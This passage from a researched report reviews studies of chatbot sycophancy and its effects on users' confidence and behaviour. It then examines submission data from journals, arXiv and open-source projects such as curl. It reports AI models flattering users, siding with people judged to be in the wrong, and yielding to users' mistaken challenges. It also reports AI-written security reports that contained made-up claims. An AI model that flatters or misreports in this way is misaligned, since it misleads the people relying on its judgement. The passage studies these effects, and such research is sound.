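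The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm. The 4-point difference in confidence between them could easily be chance, and Batista and Griffiths describe the two as statistically equivalent. But they counted any difference within 11.3 points as equivalent, which is twice the ordinary chatbot's effect on confidence. By the same margin, the ordinary chatbot would also be equivalent to one that left confidence unchanged.

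The contrast with random examples is far more convincing. Users of the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% of them had not found the rule. Those who saw random sequences found it five times as often, and the rest realized they had not found it. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), but that difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

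The fifth chatbot had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so open praise hindered discovery no more than the ordinary chatbot's behaviour did. The damage seems to come from the choice of examples. A helpful list of supporting references might mislead an author more than being told the paper is brilliant.

The study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 dealt with people's own quarrels, which they care about more than a five-minute number game. The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder noted that even the least flattering model affirmed users far more often than people did.

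In two of the experiments, with 1,605 participants in total, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The approving reply made them rate themselves 62% and 43% more in the right, and 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The effects were smaller but still clear, as people rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

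Warning people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but not its influence on them. A neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce that influence either. Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval. They included no neutral assistant, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery raising confidence and how much from criticism lowering it.

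In the number game, contradiction lowered confidence by about twice as much as confirmation raised it, which suggests that criticism affects users more than praise. Naveed and Fain found a similar but weaker pattern. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed even at the expense of accuracy. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. But it fell in 13.9% of conversations with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary one. That difference was borderline after a correction for multiple tests, and the most flattering version does not fit the pattern neatly, since confidence fell in 9.7% of its conversations.

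Flattery may therefore affect authors more by withholding a correction than by raising their confidence. None of these experiments included people who received no feedback, so they cannot show whether flattery leaves authors more confident than no feedback would. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers a preprint by Rathje and colleagues, in which participants rated themselves as more intelligent after brief conversations with agreeable chatbots. This hints that flattery can change people's view of themselves as well as of a single claim. A higher opinion of their own intelligence could carry over from one manuscript to the next.

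Candour also makes the assistant less popular. Participants in the policy discussions rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. Authors may likewise trust an honest verdict on their work less.

### Which models the experiments cover

The models in these studies vary widely in age. The *Science* study used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, while the experiments on confidence used GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.4-mini. The newest large models tested in these studies are the reviewers in *LLM-REVAL*. None of the studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

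There are some signs of improvement. GPT-5.5 scored strangers' papers almost exactly as generously as people did, and Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting users' wrong opinions, though no better at recovering from their own errors. But GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, was right on only 59.6% of questions after repeated challenges from a mistaken user, compared with 81.9% when instructed to be accurate. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the strongest current models overpraise a user's own manuscript. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is running an experiment on how flattering today's leading models are and how people respond to different levels of flattery.

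### From confidence to submission

No published experiment appears to have given some authors flattering feedback and others candid feedback, and then counted what they submitted. The closest evidence on behaviour comes from the messages that participants in the *Science* study wrote to the other person in their conflict. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. An assistant's agreement can therefore change what people send to someone else as well as how they feel, although writing an apology is very different from submitting a paper.

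The effect on submissions could be small, because authors are already so confident. In the 2021 conference survey by Rastogi and colleagues, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26% of papers. Fewer than 15% of the 9,907 forecasts were below 40%, and authors whose papers were later rejected had been almost as hopeful as those whose papers were accepted. The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women, where lower is better. Predicting 25% for every paper would have been much more accurate, with an error of about 0.19.

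In the earlier illustration, an author submits anything they think has more than a 20% chance of acceptance. Someone who already thinks the chance is 70% will submit with or without an assistant's praise, and candid feedback would have to lower their estimate to 20% or less to stop them. Flattery matters more for people with serious doubts, such as an amateur who has never submitted anything.

Even expert criticism does not reliably discourage authors. After the conference's reviews came back, at least 30% of respondents said their opinion of their own paper had improved, for both accepted and rejected papers. Only 12.3% of those eligible answered that question, and some authors with poor reviews had already withdrawn, so the true share may be lower.

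One small study, *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), measured willingness to submit, but as a matter of ownership. In it, 62.5% of participants with limited access to an AI said they would submit their essay as their own work, compared with 25% of those with unlimited access. The percentages are consistent with groups of only eight people. Participants with more AI help were less sure that the essay was theirs, which has little to do with whether they thought it was good.

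Naveed and Fain's writing experiment came closer to the right design. It had 198 people write two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant, and revise their drafts. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly flattering one. If flattery leads authors to revise less, editors could receive papers sooner and in a rougher state, though the final emails in this experiment were equally good. Every participant had to hand in both emails, so the experiment could not show whether flattery makes people more likely to submit.

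## Submission records of journals and preprint servers

The experiments do not cover the decision to submit, but journals and preprint servers keep records of submissions. Those records can show how many papers arrive, how many contain AI-written text, or how many meet the institution's standards. These measures are easy to confuse, but a rise in papers with AI-written text does not by itself mean a rise in papers that fall below those standards.

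In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues tracked volume, AI use and merit at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal they edit. They examined all 6,957 new submissions between January 2021 and February 2026, and 10,389 reviews, the 79% that reviewers entered as text instead of attaching as a PDF.

### How the journal measured AI text

The editors ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that distinguishes AI-written text from human text and gives a score from 0 to 100%. For short texts such as abstracts, the score combines the program's confidence that the author used AI with how much of the text seems affected, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that AI wrote 70% of the words. The editors sorted the abstracts into four bands, divided at 15%, 30% and 70%, and admit that these cut-offs are judgement calls. Their own article scored 8.8%, although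 they had used AI to outline the discussion and smooth awkward phrasing.

Pangram's makers report that it classifies 99.84% of human text correctly. In an independent test that Gartenberg and colleagues cite, the economists Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human passage in a thousand. Pangram missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of passages by AI models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. No editor should reject a paper because Pangram flagged it, but errors this rare could not produce a large trend across thousands of papers.

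Abstracts submitted before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 also provide a check on the detector. In the nearly two years before the release, almost every abstract scored as human. This was true even for abstracts by authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries, whose writing other detectors have wrongly flagged more often.

The editors scored the full text of 230 manuscripts to find out whether abstracts were representative of whole papers. Papers with heavily AI-written abstracts had a lot of AI text throughout, including the methods and results. But some papers with little AI text in the abstract had plenty in the body, so the lowest band probably contains some papers that AI largely wrote.

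### Volume and AI use at the journal

*Organization Science* received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT was available for about half of the earlier period, which Gartenberg and colleagues describe as "before ChatGPT". If AI was already adding to submissions in 2023, the full rise was larger than 42%. Submissions can also surge for other reasons, as they did during the Covid pandemic, when they rose by 20%.

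While total submissions grew, the number of papers with little or no AI text fell. By February 2026, most submissions contained some AI text. The editors conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the increase, which is slightly more than their counts can show. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 papers a month, all written without AI, and now receives 142, 60 of them written without AI. Of the 82 AI-assisted papers, 40 have replaced papers that people would have written unaided. The other 42 are additional, but a detector cannot determine whether their authors would have written them anyway. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would have grown so steadily from the moment ChatGPT appeared.

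### How papers with AI text fared

The journal's best measure of merit is its editors' decisions. An editor first decides whether a paper is worth sending to outside reviewers, and a refusal at this stage is called a desk rejection. Authors whose papers do well with the reviewers receive an invitation to revise. These are the results for the 4,715 papers that arrived after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Rejected at either stage |
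|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 84.6% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 79.4% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 87.7% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 87.1% |

Heavily AI-written papers were much more likely to fail the first screening and much less likely to be invited to revise. But their overall rejection rate in the last column is almost the same as that of papers with little AI text, mostly because more of their cases were unfinished. Nearly 10% of papers in the top band had received neither a rejection nor an invitation, compared with less than 4% in the bottom band, presumably because heavy AI use is recent and reviewers still had many of those papers. Among papers that had been either rejected or invited to revise, the journal had rejected 96.5% in the top band and 87.6% in the bottom band.

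Papers in the 15–30% band for AI use received slightly more invitations than those in the lowest band, though the difference could easily be chance. Authors in this band may be using AI to copy-edit while doing the thinking themselves. They may also differ from other authors in experience or topic, and the editors could not separate those differences from the effect of AI use.

Gartenberg and colleagues think editors mostly did not recognise these papers as AI-written, given the years the data cover, so the decisions probably reflect a judgement of merit more than a dislike of AI prose. Reviewers' own use of AI did not seem to distort the outcome either. More than 30% of recent reviews contain some AI text, and when the editors compared reviews of the same manuscript, those with more AI text focused more on theory and less on data. But papers with more AI-written reviews were no more likely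 to be rejected, probably because editors relied on the other reviews and on their own reading.

Since ChatGPT's release, the journal has rejected 3,981 papers, of which about 10% came from the top band and 58% had little or no AI text. Editors stop most of the heavily AI-written papers at the first screening, so these made up only 6% of the papers that went to reviewers. Most of the additional work therefore fell on the deputy editors who do that screening, and the journal has raised their number from six to eleven. These percentages are averages over more than three years, and the top band has been growing, so its share today must be higher.

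### Papers by the same author

A paper's AI score predicts rejection partly because of who uses AI. Among equally readable abstracts, one that scored 100% was about 30 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than one that scored zero. The gap shrank to 19 points when the editors also controlled for submission date and for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries. Those teams used more AI, and the journal desk-rejected their papers 32 points more often regardless of AI use.

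The editors then compared papers by the same author with different amounts of AI text. AI text no longer had a significant association with the decision, so there is little sign that a given researcher's papers fare worse when AI writes more of them. People whose papers were already weak may rely on AI most. Editors may also be influenced by an author's identity, which is the same across the papers compared. The data cannot separate these explanations. The comparison could also miss a modest effect, because it includes only authors who submitted repeatedly.

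Gartenberg and colleagues remark that the distinction makes little difference to the journal, which receives too many AI-written papers either way. But it matters for identifying the cause. If AI lets people who write weak papers write more of them, it can add to an editor's pile of low-merit papers without making any paper worse.

### The effect of journal rankings

The editors also looked for an effect of publication incentives. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then sharply increased their output in those journals. The editors matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less.

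After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions to *Organization Science* from each responsive school grew by about 0.10 papers more than those from its counterpart, or roughly one extra paper a year. All of that extra growth was in papers with AI text. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference was 0.07 and was no longer significant for the most heavily AI-written papers.

This points to incentives because every school got ChatGPT at the same time. If its arrival were the whole explanation, submissions should have grown about equally at both groups of schools. The editors had also classified the schools using data that ended in 2020, so the surge could not affect which schools counted as responsive. In a later Organization Science essay, *More Versus Better, Part III*, the editors explain why universities count papers. Promotion cases pass from departments to deans, provosts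 and boards, who are less and less able to judge the research but can easily compare paper counts. Counting worked tolerably while a paper took years to produce.

The editors acknowledge that the test has weaknesses. Schools do not publish their rewards, so the test uses their response to a ranking in 2005 as a rough stand-in for pressure on staff today. Responsive schools may also be more ambitious in other ways. More than half of the additional growth was in the 15–30% band, where papers did as well as those with little AI text. The result is therefore better evidence that incentives increase the volume of AI-assisted work than that they increase low-merit work.

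Comparing growth at the two groups of schools also doesn't rule out flattery, because the comparison cancels out anything that affected both equally, including any praise that AI gave to authors everywhere. Flattery could even contribute to the difference. Under the submission rule, praise that raises an author's estimate of the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points is worth five times as much to someone whose university pays five times as much for a publication.

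### Why AI text is a poor guide to flattery

Pangram detects AI-written prose, but not whether the author asked an assistant for an opinion. It would score a paper close to zero if a professor wrote every word and then submitted it because Claude called it brilliant, and close to 100% if someone generated the whole paper and never asked whether it was any good.

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why papers above the 30% line do badly. Authors with weak papers may turn to AI as a last resort, hoping that polished prose will get them accepted. Or authors may accept fluent text without scrutinising it, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". The editors cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which using AI raised people's confidence regardless of the quality of the result.

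Even that need not involve flattery, because an author can be impressed by smooth prose without a compliment. The journal has no record of how confident its authors were or whether they had asked an AI to assess their work.

### Whether researchers write more after adopting AI

In a much larger study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a change in individual researchers' output. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), leaving out the core AI fields, which were growing rapidly anyway. Their detector compared the words in each abstract with those in human abstracts and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They counted a researcher as an AI user from the first month in which the detector flagged one of that researcher's abstracts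 as AI-written.

After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted it. The estimated increases were largest, at up to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who may save the most effort when AI helps them write in English. These figures measure AI use and the number of papers, not the quality of the additional papers, and Kusumegi and colleagues state that they did not establish cause.

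There may be a more basic problem with the dates. As Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out, an author who posts more papers in a month has more chances to trip the detector. If each paper has a probability *p* of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is

$$q(n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 20%, that is 20% for a month with one paper and 49% for a month with three.

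Now suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, with random variation, and a useless detector flags a fifth of all papers at random. The month just before the first flag contains no flagged paper by definition, so it tends to be a month in which the author posted little. Renault and colleagues show that its average is

$$\mu(1-p)$$

where μ is the author's usual output, here 1, so the average is 0.8. Later months average 1, as they always did. A researcher who compared the two would find a 25% rise in output, although nothing had changed.

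Renault and colleagues then repeated the arXiv analysis on real papers. Their version of the original method gave an average effect of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. When they dated "adoption" from the first abstract containing an ordinary word such as *data*, *paper* or *find*, the effect was 0.37. Assigning the flags at random gave 0.30, and running the detector on papers from before ChatGPT gave 0.11. They argue that this method would find a rise whether or not AI increased output, but they do not claim that AI has no effect. The 36% should therefore not be used as an estimate of how much AI increases submissions.

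In the same study, Kusumegi and colleagues also reported a result that does not depend on when authors adopted AI. They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable AI text, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024 followed the same pattern.

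This is evidence about merit, though publication within 18 months is a rough measure because many good papers take longer. It also suggests that when AI has polished a paper's prose, the polish now misleads editors who take it as a sign of careful work.

### arXiv's monthly counts

Submissions to arXiv have accelerated since the period those data cover. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the September counts for 2016, 2024 and 2026. The September 2025 count comes from Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work.

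| September | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | about 26,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 55% |

Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in about eight years, then doubled again in two. They reached a record 42,152 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although arXiv had just limited how many papers each person could submit.

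These figures measure only volume. Some of the growth reflects interest in AI as a subject rather than the use of AI to write. Avasthi (2026), in an essay criticising the new limit, notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years. NeurIPS, which also focuses on AI, received 75% more papers in 2025 than in 2023. Avasthi adds that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, so some of the additional papers may be good science that arrived sooner.

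Evidence about the merit of arXiv submissions is weaker because the server has published few figures on it. arXiv has said that many submissions now fail its standards, and that moderators are seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more single studies split into several articles (Gault, 2026). Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejection rates had risen and that the number of papers held for closer examination had risen faster.

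A higher rejection rate can also result from stricter moderation. arXiv tightened its rules for computer science at the end of October 2025, which would have led to more rejections even if the papers had stayed the same. But a graph that its founder, Paul Ginsparg, had already given Singh shows rejections rising sharply from 2023 to September 2025. The timing makes a real increase in low-merit submissions more likely, though moderators could have become stricter without a new rule.

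Pangram analyzed about 19,000 papers from the ICLR conference and found that AI had written more than half of the text in 9% of them, according to *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026). Like the bands at *Organization Science*, this figure measures AI use, and it would need to be compared with reviewers' decisions to show anything about the papers' merit.

### Smaller preprint servers

Two smaller servers have reported similar surges, but they counted different things. One of them, engrXiv, which hosts engineering papers, reported that submissions had risen from the usual 60 or so a month to nearly 200 by August 2025. In its review of the year, engrXiv (2025) counted nearly 1,200 papers posted, up from about 640 in 2024, and said it had declined roughly half of all submissions.

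The first of those figures measures volume. The share declined partly measures merit, but it also reflects stricter moderation, since the moderators say they became more aggressive in response to the increase in submissions. They also attribute some of the growth to the server becoming better known. The number of papers they posted nearly doubled while they were being stricter, so the additional submissions can't all have been rubbish, unless much of it got past them.

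SocArXiv, a server for social science, accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than the year before. It has no count of total submissions, so this number covers only papers that met its deliberately low standard. Its moderators say the rejection rate is much higher than it used to be but have not given a figure. According to its director, Cohen (2026), the server turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, so its latest totals leave out a category that was growing elsewhere.

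SocArXiv received a paper whose author disclosed that AI had written nearly all of the text. The paper was dull and unoriginal, but its statistics seemed competent and its references real, and the moderators would have accepted it a few years earlier. It met the usual minimum standard, so they could have rejected it only for how the author had produced it. A server that started rejecting papers for that reason would record more rejections even if the quality of its submissions had not fallen.

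### Letters to medical journals

Medical journals print short letters in which readers comment on recent articles. Carlos Chaccour, a tropical disease specialist at the University of Navarra, began studying these letters after he published a malaria trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and read a letter about it that seemed to be written by a chatbot. The New York Times' *The Editor Got a Letter From ‘Dr. B.S.’* reports that his research and journal editors' accounts both point to a large number of such letters, many from people who write to one journal after another.

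This is evidence of the volume of letters and of suspected AI use. It doesn't show that the letters lack merit, since a chatbot can help someone make a fair criticism. The most likely motive is a longer list of publications, because a letter in a famous journal counts as a publication and takes far less work than a study. Someone with that motive wouldn't need a chatbot's flattery to send letters.

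### Who sends the additional papers

The people who run these servers give differing accounts of who is behind the growth. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small group of authors who each submit many low-quality papers. That pattern fits easy drafting and career incentives better than a newcomer attached to a single theory, although a flattered author could also submit many papers.

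engrXiv often receives AI-written papers from "independent researchers" with no institution, some of whom may not be real people. Its moderators used to assume that junk submissions were attempts to inflate someone's citation count. They no longer think that is the usual reason, but they do not say what has replaced it.

Ginsparg comes closest to describing flattery. He told Singh that the surge at arXiv in 2025 came mainly from new submitters, and that long-standing contributors had not started sending junk. Some of the newcomers were padding their CVs. Others acted in good faith after a chatbot encouraged them too much. He mentioned a man who spent three weeks convinced he had found a new branch of mathematics.

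Ginsparg's worry grew on a hike with his son, who asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, and without being given any technical content, it produced a professional-looking paper and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. Even if such an assistant never praises the theory, it spares a newcomer the work of writing and suggests submitting the paper. Ginsparg knows arXiv's submissions as well as anyone, but he gave no figure for how many newcomers were sincere.

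## Submission records of open-source projects

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and offer to improve. Outside contributors mostly send a project pull requests and security reports. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a maintainer reviews and either merges or closes. Maintainers are the few people with authority to alter the project, and many are volunteers who work in their spare time. A security report describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A small team usually judges it in private to keep attackers from learning of the flaw before it is fixed. Maintainers can often run the code to find out whether a reported flaw exists, so their decisions depend less on taste than a journal editor's do.

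### The curl bounty

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports on his blog for years. In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of real vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that runs such "bug bounty" programs. By the time the bounty closed, curl had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and reporters had received more than $100,000.

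Most vulnerability reports to the curl project were wrong even before AI. Of the 415 that had arrived by January 2024, 64 identified vulnerabilities and 77 identified ordinary bugs or similar. The remaining 66% identified neither, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly. AI-written reports took longer because they looked competent. In December 2023 a user reported a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was in tidy English and proposed a fix. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, spent nineteen minutes reading the code three times without finding the flaw. He then questioned the reporter, got more made-up claims in reply, and closed the case that afternoon.

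In 2025 the share of security reports that curl confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5%. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated material) and suspected AI in others. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. If three people spend half an hour on every report and one report in twenty is genuine, the team works 30 hours for each real vulnerability, compared with 10 hours at the old rate. Some of Stenberg's colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

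### What curl tried before ending the bounty

In May 2025, Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood their own report. The disclosure rule relies on honest answers, and by July the team was also receiving more bad reports that it could not immediately identify as AI-written.

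The same statement introduced instant bans for anyone who submitted slop. The bans had little effect because a banned user could open a new account the following week and there were many other reporters. HackerOne's reputation scores, which fall when a project dismisses a report, had the same weakness.

Stenberg also published a list of slop reports, which had 21 entries by July 2025. By January 2026 curl was threatening to "ridicule you in public", according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But many reporters use pseudonyms, so they probably had little to fear. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would also deter people who had found real flaws.

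The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl's notice said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems in bad faith. Stenberg also complained that human reports had worsened and that many reporters fought to have a finding classed as critical but would not help fix it.

### More reports, and more accurate ones

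Reports fell sharply after the bounty ended, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the code-hosting site, so either change could have caused the drop. GitHub's system did not suit the team, partly because it had no way to label slop or publish invalid reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

Reports then became both more numerous and more accurate. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the volume at about double the 2025 rate and the confirmed share at 15–16%, as high as before the AI reports. By November, Stenberg could write that slop had been practically gone since spring, although every one of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI. His posts give these figures:

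| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415 in total | 15% | 19% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | – |
| 2026, before November | more than 1 a day by May | 15–16% in April | about 43% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

If ordinary bugs count as useful, the share of reports that found nothing useful fell from 66% to about 41%. The number of such reports has probably still grown, because by May curl was receiving four to five times as many reports overall as in 2024. If two-thirds of the 2024 reports found nothing useful, their number has roughly tripled. Some may duplicate real discoveries, since many people now use AI tools to search the same code.

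The last row of the table comes from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that curl had asked to join. It reported 45 findings as vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Stenberg judged the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. The team had also recently raised its threshold for a minor vulnerability, which lowered the confirmed share.

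Ending the bounty may have helped remove the slop, but it cannot be the whole explanation. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did. The poll was informal, but it suggests that better AI tools mattered more than anything curl did.

### Why accurate reports are also a burden

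A valid report takes more work than an invalid one. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, someone has to write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code, agree on its severity with the reporter, and publish an advisory. In May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife had said for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

This screening burden comes from reports that meet curl's standards and benefit its users, not from low-merit submissions. One release in mid-2026 fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. In September an Anthropic researcher used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. More candid assistants would not and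 should not reduce this kind of work.

The curl team can't ignore minor flaws. Confirmed vulnerabilities get a number in a public catalogue called CVE. If curl refuses to issue one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it. Stenberg complains that AI tools now find strange combinations of settings that no real application would use, and that each still requires this paperwork if it counts as a vulnerability.

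In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg recalls only one person emailing him a report anyway, which he ignored, and no emergency arose. The maintainers rested and returned to work they enjoyed, but by late October they were again close to their limits. Since 26 October curl has required reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, and it doesn't reduce the work each report needs.

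### AI-written and human-written pull requests

Pull requests had not become a similar problem for curl when the bounty closed. About 200 automated checks run on each one, and no maintainer needs to look at it until it passes. Most projects have fewer defences. Researchers have compared how maintainers of such projects treat code from people and from AI agents, programs that carry out a whole task with little supervision.

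*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of pull requests written by Claude Code and 91.0% of human-written ones, with similar review times. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that the human-written pull requests came from the same developers and projects. The gap in acceptance rates is therefore unlikely to come from weaker programmers using AI more.

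*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a larger gap among 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests opened in five busy projects in the first half of 2025. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Maintainers then merged 95% and 96% of the approved requests, respectively, so nearly all of the difference arises when reviewers decide whether to approve. Both studies used agents from 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

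Similar review times can hide extra effort. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Reviewers often use AI too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined reviewed pull requests in projects that received both agent-written and human-written ones. People reviewed 8% of the agent-written pull requests without AI, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. Including reviews with both human and AI comments, people took part in reviewing 42% of the agent-written pull requests and 47% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent.

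Acceptance also varies with the tool and the task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 67% for Cursor and 66% for Claude, while OpenAI's Codex exceeded 80% for both new features and bug fixes. Documentation changes were accepted more often than new features or bug fixes. These differences may partly reflect who uses each tool and on which projects.

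None of these rates is strong evidence about strangers. As Farrag points out, many agent-written pull requests come from developers who already work on the project, know what it needs, and are known to its maintainers.

### Pull requests from outsiders

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, came closer to measuring what outsiders send. They collected 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular projects, fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, and projected it into 2025. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests that year than projected, or about 27,000 extra.

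The merge rate for people who contributed to a project only once was 18% below the projection, roughly a fall from 50% to 41%. But these people sent only about 5% of the extra pull requests. Recurring contributors sent the rest, and their merge rate was 3.5% below the projection.

The projection cannot show that AI was responsible, because Afroz and colleagues did not observe which pull requests used AI and had no unaffected projects for comparison. Any other change in 2025 would look the same in their data. They did repeat the test with a false starting date of January 2024 and found no spurious effect on pull requests.

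Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied only pull requests that maintainers had called slop. They searched titles and labels in 10,000 popular projects for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam", and removed false matches by hand. That left 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and stayed near that level through July.

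Maintainers merged 11 of the pull requests labelled as slop, or 0.6%. This low rate is expected, because maintainers had usually applied the label themselves to pull requests they did not want. Half of those closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours of being opened, though this does not measure how long anyone worked on them. Only 14% of contributors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI.

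The true number of slop pull requests is higher, because most maintainers who reject one don't label it. Maintainers may also have labelled some clumsy human work as slop. In 117 cases their only stated reason was that the code looked AI-generated, and in 439 they gave no reason. Two projects, both popular with Python programmers, supplied 42% of the sample.

Most of the 1,074 authors sent only one such pull request, though one sent 52. The typical change was small, adding 33 lines across two files. Even a small change takes someone's attention, and a quick look at the project would have prevented many of the problems maintainers cited, such as duplicating someone else's open pull request (76 cases) or proposing a change with no apparent value (92).

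### Rules adopted by projects and platforms

AI policies are still uncommon. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Hora and Robbes that found them in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 78% allowed AI assistance, 74% required a person to be involved, and 51% required disclosure. The Ghostty terminal project requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand the code they submit, and penalises careless AI work. The Linux kernel project requires a person to take legal responsibility for AI-assisted code, and directs duplicate AI-generated security reports away from its private mailing list.

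Other rules limit who may contribute or how much. Projects described in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) close some pull requests automatically, cap the number per person, or no longer accept any. Some require contributors to get approval first. One version, called vouching, requires an established member to endorse a newcomer. In the sample collected by Raskin and colleagues, bots had closed about 6% of the closed pull requests, for reasons such as missing proof of testing or a suspiciously new account. One project uses a bot to request a screenshot or video showing that a human has tested the change.

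The hosting platform Codeberg, a smaller alternative to GitHub, changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models. GitHub has announced several features that let projects limit outside contributions.

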